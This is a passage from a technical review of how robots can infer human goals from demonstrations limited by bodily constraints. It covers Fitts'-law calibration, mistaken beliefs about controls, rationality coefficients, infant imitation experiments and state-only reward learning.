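For each action, the differences in probability are added up over all possible next states, and the mismatch is the largest of these totals. If γ is 0.9 and rewards lie between −1 and 1, the multiplier is 90 and the largest possible loss is 20. If a person misses the tray one percentage point more often than the robot, the mismatch is 0.02 and the loss is at most 1.8. With a gap of ten points, the limit rises to 18, which is so close to the largest possible loss that the guarantee is nearly useless.

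Viano and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's. Viano and colleagues bound how well the robot does at a task it is imitating, in the body it learned with, whereas Skalse and Abate ask whether the inferred reward is right about every policy, including ones nobody demonstrated. A robot whose body is nearly the same as the person's can safely imitate them without knowing what they want.

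To cope with larger mismatches, Viano and colleagues treat the demonstrator's dynamics as a disturbed version of the robot's. During training, an imaginary opponent makes the most damaging change it can to the robot's dynamics, within a limit the designer sets with a number, α. When α is 0.9, nine tenths of each transition follows the robot's real dynamics and the opponent controls the rest. The learner must still match the demonstrator's visits. In small and continuous simulated tasks, its performance held up better under mismatched dynamics than the standard method's.

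The method's main attraction is that it needs no model of the demonstrator's body, but it also cannot identify which parts of the behaviour came from that body. Its rewards depend only on states, so they cannot include a penalty for effort. If a person with a weak arm leaves cups on the worktop, the robot will reliably try to leave them there too, even when something jogs its arm. Allowing for a much weaker demonstrator also means giving the opponent more power, so a strong and steady robot would have to train for accidents that its own body rarely has.

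## Measuring a demonstrator on tasks with known goals

When a researcher asks someone to touch a dot, the learner is given the goal, so it can attribute the misses and the slowness to the person's body and skill. Engineers call this step calibration. The learner can then hold its model of the person's body and skill fixed while it infers the goals of other movements. The method relies on two assumptions that observation alone can't supply: that the person is pursuing the goal they were given, and that they bring the same body and skill to both tasks. With these assumptions, the learner can reject many of the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann proved would otherwise fit any behaviour.

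### Touching dots before moving cups

Suppose a person touches dots 300 mm away as fast as they can without missing. A dot 100 mm wide takes them 0.70 seconds on average, and a dot 20 mm wide takes 1.30 seconds. Under Fitts' law, these dots have difficulties of 2 and 4 bits. The two extra bits add 0.60 seconds, so b is 0.30 seconds per bit, and a is 0.70 − 2 × 0.30, or 0.10 seconds.

The same person then carries a cup 300 mm to a tray in 1.0 seconds. If they were hurrying, they spent 0.9 seconds on precision, which is enough for 3 bits, so they were aiming for a zone 43 mm wide. With a standard b of 0.15, the estimate would have been 5 mm.

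Ten touches of each dot would be enough. If the time for the same movement varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, random error in the calibration typically changes the 43 mm estimate by about 6 per cent. The same variation in the single cup movement could put the estimate anywhere from 33 to 56 mm, so recording more cup movements would help more than testing more dots.

The choice of dots also affects the error in b, which would be four times as large with difficulties of 3 and 3.5 bits instead of 2 and 4. In *Amortised Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation for User Models of Pointing*, Keurulainen, Westerlund and colleagues (2023) trained a program to choose the targets. They trained it on simulated people whose noise was known, with more reward for more accurate estimates of that noise. The program learns to plan a whole series of tests together. On a simpler problem, estimating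 a curve from two measurements, planning both together gave about half the error of choosing each one as if it were the last.

When no formula describes a person's errors, a learner can look for their pattern in examples. Schrum, Hedlund and Gombolay (2021), in *Improving Robot-Centric Learning from Demonstration via Personalized Embeddings*, showed 34 people twelve recorded drives towards a ball and asked them to steer as the car should have done. A neural network learned each person's habits, such as turning the wheel too far or too late, from the differences between their steering and the correct steering supplied by a planning program. Correcting for these habits improved people's steering by 63 per cent on a drive held back for testing. Experience with cars or video games did not significantly predict the habits, so a questionnaire about experience would have been a poor substitute for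 the test.

The method assumes that the shortest route is the only right one for each drive. As Schrum and colleagues acknowledge, some drivers prefer the scenic route, and this method would treat that preference as bad steering.

### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Someone who thinks a joystick moves the robot arm further than it does will keep stopping short, even with a steady hand. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) argue in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* that many apparent mistakes are nearly optimal actions for the dynamics the person believes in, which differ from the real ones.

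Recording what each action led to would only give the learner the real dynamics. To find the believed ones, it works backwards from the person's choices on tasks with known goals:

1. Take a candidate belief about what each action does.
2. For each task, calculate how good every action would look to someone with that belief. This is the reward they would expect next, plus the discounted value of continuing from there.
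3. Use the Boltzmann-rational model to turn these values into probabilities.
4. Keep the belief that makes the recorded actions most probable.

One task is not enough, because if the person only ever steers to one target, anything they do can be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to it. Using different targets rules out that explanation. The learner can also assume that people expect only results that some action could really produce, as if they had mixed up the buttons.

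Reddy and colleagues tested the method on a simulated person who had mixed up the buttons for moving around a grid. Standard IRL learned the wrong reward from this person's demonstrations, but learned an accurate one when it used the person's beliefs, as inferred from the known tasks. A method that inferred beliefs and rewards together did much worse. These simulations used 1,000 demonstrations for each known task, far more than a real person would give.

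The user study needed far fewer known tasks. Twelve people played a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags could be in any of nine places, each of which served as a known task. Each person made 45 landings with help and 45 without. The learner's comparison of 100 possible settings of the game's physics showed that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did.

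To help, the software worked out where each command would have taken the craft in the slower game, then fired the engines that would take the real craft there. It didn't need to know where the person wanted to land. With this help, people made significantly more successful landings and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

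The software used beliefs learned from earlier participants to help each person. When Reddy and colleagues later fitted the model to each person's own unassisted landings, they got the same result. If a misconception is this widely shared, a designer could measure it once and use that measurement for new people.

### Telling a mistaken belief from a physical limit

People who knew how fast the game ran but couldn't react in time might also play as if it were slower. Reddy and colleagues raise the similar possibility that people know the real dynamics but can't plan with them quickly enough. The landings alone don't show which explanation is right.

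Mistaken beliefs can cause large errors. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) had two monkeys steer a cursor to known targets using only their brain activity. The researchers set the rule that turned this activity into movement, so they knew it exactly. They estimated what the monkeys expected their commands to do. The mismatch between these expectations and the actual rule explained about 65 per cent of the movement errors, although the monkeys were practised and reached nearly every target. An observer who saw only the cursor would probably have called these errors noise. Mistaken beliefs may account for less of the error in moving an arm one has used since birth.

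Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, tested participants' beliefs about the controls separately from their physical limits. Participants used a sip-and-puff device, a straw that lets people with severe motor impairments control a wheelchair or robot with hard and soft sips and puffs. To measure beliefs, the first test showed participants an action and asked them to choose the command for it. The second test measured breath control by showing them a command, such as "Soft Puff", and asking them to produce it.

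Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward. One user remembers this 95 per cent of the time and otherwise thinks it takes a hard puff. When they try a soft puff, it comes out hard 30 per cent of the time, but their hard puffs always come out hard. The device will register a hard puff in 0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05, or 33.5 per cent, of attempts to move forward. Perfect memory of the controls would reduce this only to 30 per cent, while perfect breath control would reduce it to 5 per cent.

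The remedies therefore differ. A designer can address a wrong belief by teaching the person how the controls work, or by translating their commands as Reddy and colleagues did, but the system has to allow for unsteady breath. Gopinath and colleagues compared two kinds of help, with ten people steering a simulated robot along set paths. When the system replaced commands it classified as unintended, people finished more trials in time and reported less effort. When it only blocked those commands, they took longer than with no help, though Gopinath and colleagues suggest blocking could help people learn the controls. The system was given the path in advance, which made unintended commands easier to recognise than they would be in a home.

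*Control Interface Remapping for Bias-Aware Assistive Teleoperation* (2022) addresses users who can't reach every position of a joystick or similar device. Its method measures how each person uses the controls and builds a personal map from their movements to the robot's commands.

The distinction also affects what a learner should infer about what the person wants, because people plan around limits they know about. Someone who knows their arm pulls 8 mm to the right can aim 8 mm to the left and land in the centre. If they don't know, they will land 8 mm to the right, perhaps against a laptop they wanted to avoid. A learner that assumes they knew about the pull will then conclude that they didn't mind hitting the laptop.

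### Learning a person's errors instead of assuming them

Fitts' law and the sip-and-puff model both specify in advance the kinds of error a person can make. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) investigates whether a learner can instead discover a person's systematic errors. It trains a neural network to predict what a person would do on a given map with a given reward. The learner infers an unknown reward by adjusting it until the network's prediction matches the person's behaviour.

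To do this, Shah and colleagues had to assume that the person plans in the same way in similar tasks. They also had to assume either that the learner knows the person's goals in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal, and they tried both versions.

The tests used simulated people in grids of 14 by 14 squares. One planned perfectly, and five made systematic errors, such as giving in to a nearby temptation or underestimating how often their steps would go astray. Each of the six also had a version with random errors. The table shows the percentage of the best possible reward that a planner obtained by using the inferred reward, averaged over each group.

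| Human model | No random errors | Random errors | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact planner, person assumed optimal | 96 | 48 | 72 |
| Network, person assumed optimal | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, person assumed Boltzmann-rational | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, errors learned with some known goals | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, errors learned without known goals | 87 | 86 | 86 |

Learning the person's errors from tasks with known goals gained about ten points over the Boltzmann assumption, but only about three points over assuming that the person was nearly optimal. With neither known goals nor that second assumption, the learner obtained less than 3 per cent of the possible reward.

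Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning a person's errors is smaller than the loss from planning approximately with a network. When the person planned perfectly, the exact planner obtained 98 per cent and the network that learned from known goals obtained 87 per cent. But the exact planner did badly when people made random errors, and anyone moving a real arm makes them. For physical limits, the best compromise is probably an exact model with a few measured quantities, such as the size of a person's random errors. Learning the errors from known goals also took 7,000 demonstrations, far more than anyone could ask of one person.

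### Feedback that asks less of the body

A designer can also reduce a person's errors by giving them better controls. *DexDirect* (2026) compares three control systems, with ten participants, five tasks and the same time for each system. Participants produced 481 successful demonstrations when they guided the robot arm directly by hand, and 151 and 28 with the two teleoperation systems. With the least successful system, nobody managed to wipe a whiteboard or type on a keyboard. Since the goals were the same, these failures reflect the controls more than what people wanted.

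*How Should We Teach Robots?* (2026) found that hand gestures were sometimes a workable alternative when guiding the robot's arm was unsafe or physically demanding.

Comparisons depend even less on the person's body, because the robot shows two movements and the person says which is better. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that a learner should use a separate rationality coefficient β for each kind of feedback. They give people known goals and choose the β that makes those people's answers or demonstrations most probable.

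In a test of this approach, seven people gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five goals. Slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. For each goal, the learner fitted β using data from the other four. The fitted β worked better for demonstrations than the usual value of 1, but it made little difference for comparisons because people answered them almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to ask for.

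In simulations, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations when β was low, even if β was the same for both. Suppose a cup can land on any of 20 spots, and the learner knows that the person wants one of four particular spots. The right spot is worth one point and the others nothing. With β at 1, about three quarters of demonstrations land on the other 16 spots and give the learner no information about which of the four the person wants. A comparison can be limited to two of those four.

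We can measure the average information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. At a β of 1, a demonstration gives 0.045 bits and a comparison 0.080. At a β of 5, a demonstration gives 1.65 bits and a comparison only 0.47, because a reliable person can pick out one spot from all 20. Someone with poor control of their arm but good judgement might have a β of 1 for demonstrations and 5 for comparisons, which would make a comparison about ten times as informative as a demonstration.

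If β is uncertain, Ghosal and colleagues recommend a low estimate. As with the spilled coffee, a β that is too high makes the learner more confident in a wrong conclusion, while one that is too low mainly leaves it less certain. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* also reports that, with little data, inference worked best when the learner underestimated the expert's rationality.

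Fitting β can't correct every kind of error. It didn't help with simulated people who were too optimistic about their chances, partly because the best β changed from one goal to another. The same would happen with someone who has an unsteady hand, because they don't miss less often when more is at stake.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not use β. For each demonstrator, the learner keeps every reward under which that person's behaviour falls short of optimal by at most a given amount. Calibration could supply that amount, provided the person falls no further short on the new task than during calibration.

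Comparisons can be unreliable too, because people's judgements have biases. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* proposes giving each judgement its own β, according to how reliable it is likely to be. A learner could do the same for demonstrations, using a lower β for those a person gives when tired.

### When the measurements go out of date

A person's abilities can change soon after calibration. *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (Yang, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) describes a twelve-day study in the home of a 39-year-old man with paralysed arms and legs. He controlled a robot through sleeves that detected faint muscle signals in his forearms. Each day, he attempted gestures on cue so that the software could learn which signals went with which gesture. The researchers fitted the set of gestures to each hand,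 keeping five for the left and reducing the right to three.

They typically had to retrain the software twice a day, most often because a sleeve had shifted or its contact with the skin had changed. After a night without sleep, the man appeared to miss several cues, which software could misclassify as weak muscle signals. He also got faster with practice. In the second week, the time he needed to fetch a cup and drink fell by about 33 seconds a day, or roughly 200 seconds over the week. A learner that still used the first day's measurements might infer that he wanted the drink much more than before.

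Tiredness has the opposite effect. Suppose the person who touched the dots has a b of 0.30 in the morning and 0.36 by the evening. Placing a cup within the same 43 mm zone then takes 1.18 seconds instead of 1.0. A learner that still uses the morning's b will infer a zone of 27 mm and wrongly conclude that the person has become more particular. Including a few known targets among the demonstrations would reveal the change in b.

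People may also try less hard for a researcher than for themselves. If they take 10 per cent longer than they need to over the dots, the learner will estimate a as 0.11 and b as 0.33. When they later hurry to place a cup in 1.0 seconds, it will infer a zone of 55 mm instead of 43 mm. Measuring people during everyday tasks with obvious goals, such as plugging in their own phone, might reduce this error.

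### Wishes that affect the test

People told to touch a dot can differ in how much they mind missing it. Keurulainen and colleagues account for this difference in their third model, in which a person looks at a target and presses a key to select it. Looking again takes time but reduces the risk of an error. A person may look again because their eye movements are noisy or because they hate mistakes. The model therefore has a separate number for how much the person values accuracy, which the program estimates from both the times and the errors.

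Systems that share control with a user face a similar difficulty. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a review, notes that users differ in reaction time, precision and strength, and also in how much help they want. It describes a strategy that gives the robot more control when the user takes too long or gives erratic commands. Under this strategy, a person who is slow but wants to do the task themselves would get help they don't want.

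Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by setting a points penalty for misses and delays, as Dean and colleagues did, but participants still have to care about the points. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes they can "incept" a goal into a person's head. Someone who finds the dots tedious may tap carelessly, and the learner will then underestimate how precisely they can place a cup.

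## How human observers allow for physical limits

People can often tell whether a friend won't lift a box or can't, usually without measuring the friend's strength. They see that the friend's arm is in a sling, or have heard about a bad back, and allow for it. Psychologists have looked for early signs of this ability in infants, who have had little time to learn about other people's bodies.

### A lamp switched on with the forehead

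In 1988, the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff showed 14-month-olds an adult who leaned forward and lit up a box by touching it with her forehead. A week later, two thirds of the infants did the same, although pressing the box by hand would have been easier. In *Rational imitation of goal-directed actions in 14-month-olds* (2001), Gergely, Bekkering and Király suspected that the infants copied the adult because she could have used her hands and didn't.

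To test this, an experimenter pretended to be cold and asked for a blanket. In front of 13 infants, she draped it over her shoulders and left her hands in view. In front of 14 others, she held it closed with both hands. She then lit a lamp three times by touching it with her forehead. A week later, the infants had the lamp to themselves for 20 seconds. An infant counted as copying her if its head touched the lamp or came within 10 cm of it.

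Nine of the 13 infants who had seen free hands copied her, but only three of the 14 who had seen occupied hands did. (The 2001 report gives these proportions as 75 and 27 per cent, which doesn't match its own counts. The usual figures of 69 and 21 per cent match them.) Some of the others remembered what she did. Six of the 11 who didn't copy her after seeing occupied hands pointed at the experimenter, often smiling or giggling, and then lit the lamp by hand.

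Gergely and colleagues proposed that infants expect people to use the most efficient action available. If the adult's hands were free, she must have had some reason to use her head instead. If her hands were occupied, using her head was her best option, and an infant with free hands has no reason to copy her.

In the Boltzmann-rational model, the adult cannot choose to use her hand while she is holding the blanket. Suppose an observer gives a 10 per cent probability to a reward under which using the head is 2 points better than using the hand, and 90 per cent to one under which it is 2 points worse. With β at 1, an adult with free hands uses her head 88 per cent of the time under the first reward and 12 per cent under the second. Seeing her use her head once therefore raises the probability of the first reward from 10 to 45 per cent. If her hands are occupied, she uses her head under either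 reward, so the probability stays at 10 per cent.

This doesn't explain everything the infants did. All of them used their hands at least once, and most of those who copied had already lit the lamp by hand. Király, Csibra and Gergely concede in *Beyond rational imitation* that the original explanation was unfalsifiable as it stood, because both copying and not copying counted as signs of rationality.

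### Distraction, posture and teaching

Infants who see an adult wrapped in a blanket may be distracted by it and pay less attention to her head. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment and found the same pattern: 10 of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands were occupied. For a third group, the experimenter wrapped herself in the blanket before a five-minute warm-up game and kicked a ball to the infant instead of throwing it. Her hands were still occupied when she touched the lamp with her head, but 11 of 15 infants copied her.

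That is hard to reconcile with the original explanation, which predicts little copying whenever the hands are occupied. But if nine infants had copied instead of 11, the difference from the 4 of 14 wouldn't have been statistically significant. The warm-up may also have changed what the infants inferred, because an adult who kicks a ball for five minutes when she could put down her blanket might seem to prefer not to use her hands.

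Paulus and colleagues suggested another explanation in 2011, that infants copy an action more readily when it matches one they can make. Infants lean on their hands for balance when they touch a lamp with their head, and the adult with free hands had also rested them on the table. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* (Heimann, Edorsson and colleagues, 2017) describes their test of this idea. Infants copied often when the adult's hands rested on two balls, although her hands were full. They copied less when she held her hands in the air, or when a button fastened the blanket and her hands hung free underneath it.

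Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, object that the infants couldn't see the adult's hands under the buttoned blanket and may not have known what a button does, so they could have thought the adult was holding it closed. This objection doesn't apply to the demonstration in which the adult's hands were in the air.

Other results count against the posture explanation. The adult who kicked the ball didn't have her hands on the table either, yet most infants copied her. In experiments by Király and colleagues, only three of 28 copying infants first touched the lamp with their forehead. The rest used their mouth, nose or cheek, or only came close to the lamp, so they were hardly reproducing the adult's movement. In *Rational imitation in 12-month-old infants*, Schwier, van Maanen and colleagues found selective copying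 in a task with no blanket and no posture to match. An adult made a toy animal take an unusual route, and infants copied that route more when no barrier had blocked the simpler one.

Király and colleagues now favour an explanation based on teaching. They showed 69 infants the lamp, and the experimenter spoke to some and ignored the rest. Whether her hands were free made a difference only when she had addressed the infant. The infants watched for about the same time in every condition, and the blanket was the same, so distraction is an unlikely explanation. Király and colleagues think that infants take a demonstration addressed to them as a lesson in how people use the lamp. In this account, infants still allow for the adult's occupied hands, but to decide which parts of the lesson to ignore.

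### How well the result holds up

Heimann and colleagues tested 63 children and found no difference. Their experimenters put on the blanket without shivering or saying they were cold, so the children may not have understood why the hands were out of sight. The study wasn't designed to test this possibility, and Heimann and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which 12-month-olds copied selectively without any spoken explanation, but there the adult's hands were visibly tied to the table.

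In *Fourteen-month-olds adapt their imitative behavior in light of a model's constraints*, Gellén and Buttelmann (2017) showed 82 infants an adult who operated one device with her head and sat on another. Each infant saw her both with her hands free and with her hands occupied. The infants copied her more when her hands were free, but copying was rare overall. The table includes only the first demonstration each infant saw.

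| Study | Copied when hands were free | Copied when hands were occupied or covered |
|---|---|---|
| Gergely and colleagues | 9 of 13 | 3 of 14 |
| Beisert and colleagues, original conditions | 10 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Király and colleagues, infants addressed | 11 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| Heimann and colleagues | 12 of 26 | 17 of 37 |
| Gellén and Buttelmann | 7 of 37 | 1 of 38 |

In total, 46 per cent copied the demonstrator when the demonstrator's hands were free, and 24 per cent did when the hands were occupied or covered. These totals are rough because the procedures differed and the table leaves out other studies, including those of Paulus and colleagues. They suggest the difference is real in some versions of the task, but they can't show which explanation is right.

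The difference also seems to fade with age. Gellén and Buttelmann (2019), in *Rational imitation declines within the second year of life*, tested 293 children aged 18, 24 and 36 months. No age group copied the adult significantly more when her hands were free than when they were occupied. Older children copied more overall and looked at the adult more often afterwards, which may mean that copying had become partly social. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018), in *The Rationality of (Over)imitation*, note that children and adults often copy steps that serve no purpose. A three-year-old may therefore understand that the adult's hands were occupied and still copy her.

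Small infant studies can mislead. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* tested another well-known finding, that infants prefer helpful characters to unhelpful ones, with 567 infants in 37 laboratories, and found no such preference. The lamp experiment doesn't appear to have been tested on that scale.

### Judging a goal by the effort spent on it

Effort can also show how much somebody wants something. In *Ten-month-old infants infer the value of goals from the costs of actions* (Liu, Ullman and colleagues, 2017), infants watched a cartoon ball jump over walls to reach two characters. It reached both equally often, but cleared higher walls for one of them. When the ball could then reach either character easily, infants looked longer if it chose the one it had worked less for. Researchers take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the ball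 to choose the character it had worked harder for. The results were similar with wide gaps and steep slopes, which makes it less likely that the infants were responding to height alone.

Liu and colleagues suggest that infants have a simple model of planning, in which an agent acts when the reward is greater than the effort. Suppose a ball will jump over a wall to reach a circle if the jump takes 2 points of effort, but turns back if it takes 3. To reach a square, it will make a jump that takes 1 point but turns back at one that takes 2. The circle is then worth between 2 and 3 points to the ball, and the square between 1 and 2.

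An observer can rank the two goals without knowing exactly how much effort each wall takes. The same ball faced the same walls, so if every wall took twice the effort, the circle would still be worth more. Comparing two agents is harder, because a wall that takes one of them 2 points of effort may take the other 10.

An observer who estimates how hard an action is together with how rewarding the goal is can also distinguish inability from indifference. If the ball turns back at a high wall on the way to the square, it may be unable to jump that high or may not care enough about the square. If it later clears the same wall to reach the circle, it was able to make the jump, so the square probably wasn't worth the effort. An observer who had decided after the first attempt that the ball was weak would have to change their mind.

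### What the observer needs to know

These inferences relate an action to its goal and to the constraints on the agent. Király and colleagues explain that, if people act efficiently, an observer who knows two of these can work out the third. Wik (2021), in *Teleological Stance*, describes an experiment in which infants saw a shape jump over a spot hidden behind a screen. When the screen was removed and there was no obstacle, 12-month-olds looked longer, as if they had assumed that something was in the way, but nine-month-olds did not look longer. Infants can apparently infer a constraint they haven't seen by the age of 12 months.

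Wik combined 15 papers on whether infants expect efficient action, covering 1,020 infants aged 3 to 15 months. The average effect was 0.43 standard deviations, though signs of publication bias suggest that the true effect may be smaller. In 17 control conditions, many of which first showed an agent making needless detours, the infants showed no clear expectation about what the agent would do next. A Boltzmann-rational learner that was sure of the agent's abilities would have inferred that the agent liked detours. The infants' apparent lack of expectation makes more sense when the reason for a detour is unknown.

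Observers may also draw on experience of their own bodies. Three-month-olds can't yet pick things up, but researchers can give them "sticky mittens" that cling to toys. Liu and Almeida (2022), in *Knowing before doing*, report that after training with the mittens, and under some conditions without it, infants expect other people to reach efficiently. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, also found that 3-month-olds could learn the goal of another person's reach before they could reach for things themselves.

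The mittens may work for reasons that have little to do with how moving feels. Ni Choisdealbha and Meltzoff (2026) point out in *Exploring infant action processing* that infants who use them also learn what reaching causes. A similar body therefore seems helpful to an observer but not essential.

### Pain, tremor and other hidden limits

A painful back is harder to see than a blanket. Suppose the effort and pain of bending down amount to 1 point for most people but 6 for someone with a painful back. If that person leaves a book on the floor, an observer who assumes a healthy back will conclude that picking it up is worth less than 1 point to them, when it could be worth nearly 6. If they do bend down for a letter, the observer will conclude that the letter is worth at least 1 point, when it must be worth at least 6. Either way, the observer is likely to underestimate how much the person wants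 things.

The observer makes this mistake partly because they assume that people act efficiently. The person is acting efficiently given their back pain, but the observer, whose own back is healthy, underestimates how hard it is for them to bend. The observer is still right to rank the letter above the book, because the person bent down for the letter and not for the book. But if the pain comes and goes, even that ranking may be wrong, since the letter may have arrived on a day when bending hurt less.

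A tremor is easier to see, but people adapt to keep it from causing trouble. Someone whose hands shake may fill a cup only halfway to avoid spills. An observer who sees the half-full cup but not the hand could easily infer that the person wanted less tea.

The infant experiments don't show how well people allow for such limits, because they used blankets, barriers and walls, which anyone could see or guess at. When Liu and colleagues published their results, the Harvard Gazette (2017) listed, as questions for further research, whether infants allow for the chance that an action will fail and for how risky or unpleasant the action feels. Both questions apply to physical limits, since a tremor makes failure more likely and pain makes an action unpleasant.

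Adults can also ask about a limit or be told about it. The experimenter with the blanket shivered and said she was cold, and a wince or a remark about a bad back could likewise reveal a limit that nobody can see. Observers lose this clue as well when people hide their pain out of pride or politeness.

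## Learning the goal without copying the demonstrator's actions

Recordings often contain no wince or remark that would reveal a demonstrator's limits. A robot can do without such clues by learning a score for each state of the world, such as the position of a cup, and ignoring the actions that produced it. It then finds its own way to states with high scores. If the demonstrator used a slow joystick, that shouldn't matter as long as the cup ended up where they wanted it.

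### Tying the reward to states

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a mathematical reason for ignoring actions. They start from an older result, that adding the following term to the reward for each step never changes the best behaviour:

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ is any function that gives each state a number, and γ is the discount factor. Because Φ can be any such function, the formula of Rolland and colleagues left one number per state undetermined.

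The term causes trouble when the learner attaches rewards to actions. Suppose a person wants a cup on a tray, and a full push on the joystick carries it exactly there. The learner may give 5 points for the push itself. If the same push moves a faster robot's arm twice as far, the cup overshoots the tray, but the robot still gets 5 points. It would get none if the learner gave the points for the cup ending up on the tray.

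Fu and colleagues prove that a reward can give the right behaviour under all dynamics only if it depends on states alone. They also prove a partial converse, which applies when the person's true reward depends only on states and the dynamics meet a technical condition. In that case, a state-only reward that explains the behaviour under one set of dynamics gives the right behaviour under all of them.

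*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists four conditions its method needs to recover the true reward: the reward depends only on states, actions have deterministic outcomes, the visited states are sufficiently connected, and the fit is exact. Real demonstrators violate at least the first two. People mind exertion, so their reward also depends on their actions, and an unsteady hand makes outcomes uncertain.

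A learner whose reward function depends only on states cannot represent the effort of shelving books. If a person leaves books in a pile to avoid that effort, the learner will infer that the person prefers piles. Ignoring the demonstrator's actions therefore helps when physical limits affect how the person reaches a goal, but not when they affect which goal the person settles for.

### Scoring progress towards the goal

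Li, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *When a Robot Is More Capable than a Human*, apply the strategy to people whose controls restrict them. They assume that the demonstrator heads for the right goal and takes the best route the controls allow. The robot can do everything the demonstrator could and more. Their method has four parts:

1. **Score the demonstrated states.** A state from which the demonstrator needed n more steps gets a score of δⁿ, where δ is slightly less than 1. With δ at 0.95, the goal scores 1, a state 16 steps away scores 0.44, and one 32 steps away scores 0.19. A neural network learns to predict these scores.
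2. **Reward progress.** The robot's reward for each step is the change in score.
3. **Estimate confidence.** The learner runs the network several times, each time with random parts switched off. It trusts a score if the predictions vary no more than they do for the most uncertain of the demonstrated states.
4. **Fill in the gaps.** When the robot's own path runs from one trusted state to another, the learner gives the states between them intermediate scores. All other unfamiliar states get a target of zero.

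The first two parts come from a 2021 method. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that this method uses time in the demonstration as a stand-in for progress. The method gave a target score of zero to every state the robot reached by itself, which discouraged the robot from looking for shortcuts.

Suppose a demonstration takes 32 steps around the edge of a grid. The robot follows it for 8 steps, cuts the corner in 8 diagonal moves, and rejoins the route 8 steps from the goal. Its score is 0.29 when it leaves the route and 0.66 when it returns. When the robot is halfway across, the new method treats it as 16 steps from the goal and gives it a score of 0.44. Under the older method, the robot would have lost 0.29 points as soon as it left the route.

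The learner updates the scores as the robot practises by trial and error. At first, the learner replaces nearly all the filled-in scores with zero, then does so less and less often. Without this, the robot relied too heavily on early guesses and failed to learn a simulated picking task.

The score doesn't use the demonstrator's actions, but it still depends on their pace. If a joystick user needs 60 seconds to line up the gripper with a cup's handle, the states before the alignment count as 60 seconds further from the goal, even if the robot could do it in one second. If other recordings show a quicker grasp by the rim, the robot may favour the rim only because the person found the handle difficult.

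### From a grid to a robot arm

Li and colleagues first tested the method in a grid where the demonstrator could move only up, down, left and right, while the robot could also move diagonally. The single demonstration took 32 steps, and the shortest route for the robot took 24. The robot averaged 25.2 steps, while every other method averaged more than 32. But with ten rounds of initial training on the demonstration instead of two, the robot's average rose to 33.5 steps, longer than the demonstration.

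In a simulated maze, the demonstrator had only a tenth of the robot's maximum acceleration. The robot reached the goal in 100 per cent of attempts, against 12 per cent with behavioural cloning, and took about 100 steps where the demonstrator took 264. Cloning was a weak baseline here, since it usually failed to reach a goal that its demonstrator could reach. The 2021 method took 113 steps, so most of the reduction in steps came from scoring states, and about a tenth came from the confidence estimate and filled-in scores.

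A real robot arm had to grasp a cube and lift it slightly. People gave 550 demonstrations in simulation, using a game controller that moved the arm along one axis at a time. Cloning reproduced their slow, segmented movements and took 100 seconds on the real arm. The new method moved the arm along several axes at once and took 12 seconds. Li and colleagues call this ten times faster, but it is closer to eight times faster.

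This is good evidence that a robot can discard restrictions on the route. The cube was always in one of three places, and the robot received data on the cube's position and whether the gripper was holding it, so it didn't have to work out from images what counted as progress. The researchers had also set the task, so there was no doubt that the demonstrators had achieved what they wanted.

### When the limit spoils the result

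The person who carries coffee with a joystick spills three quarters of it before reaching the tray. If the state includes the amount of coffee, the method gives this ending the highest possible score. A robot that arrives with a full cup is in a state that no demonstration contains. The learner fills in scores only between two trusted states, and no trusted state follows the robot's arrival with a full cup, so this better ending may well get a target of zero.

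If the state includes only the cup's position, the robot's learned goal will neither encourage nor discourage spilling. The designers' choice of what to include in the state therefore limits which goals the robot can learn.

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) also rely on how the demonstration ends. They train a network on videos of different bodies doing the same task, so that frames showing similar progress get similar codes. The goal is the average code of the videos' last frames, and the robot's reward increases as the code of its current frame gets closer to that average. In a simulated sweeping task, a long stick took 48 steps on average and a gripper took 111, but both ended with the objects in the same zone. The learned reward also worked for bodies that weren't in the videos.

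Averaging the endings of many demonstrations should cancel random errors but not consistent ones, such as an arm that always lands 8 mm to the left or controls that always spill the coffee. Zakka and colleagues assume that every demonstration succeeds. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) drops that assumption and uses human feedback. In the coffee example, people could say they prefer a full cup even though none of them managed to deliver one.

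### When the manner is the point

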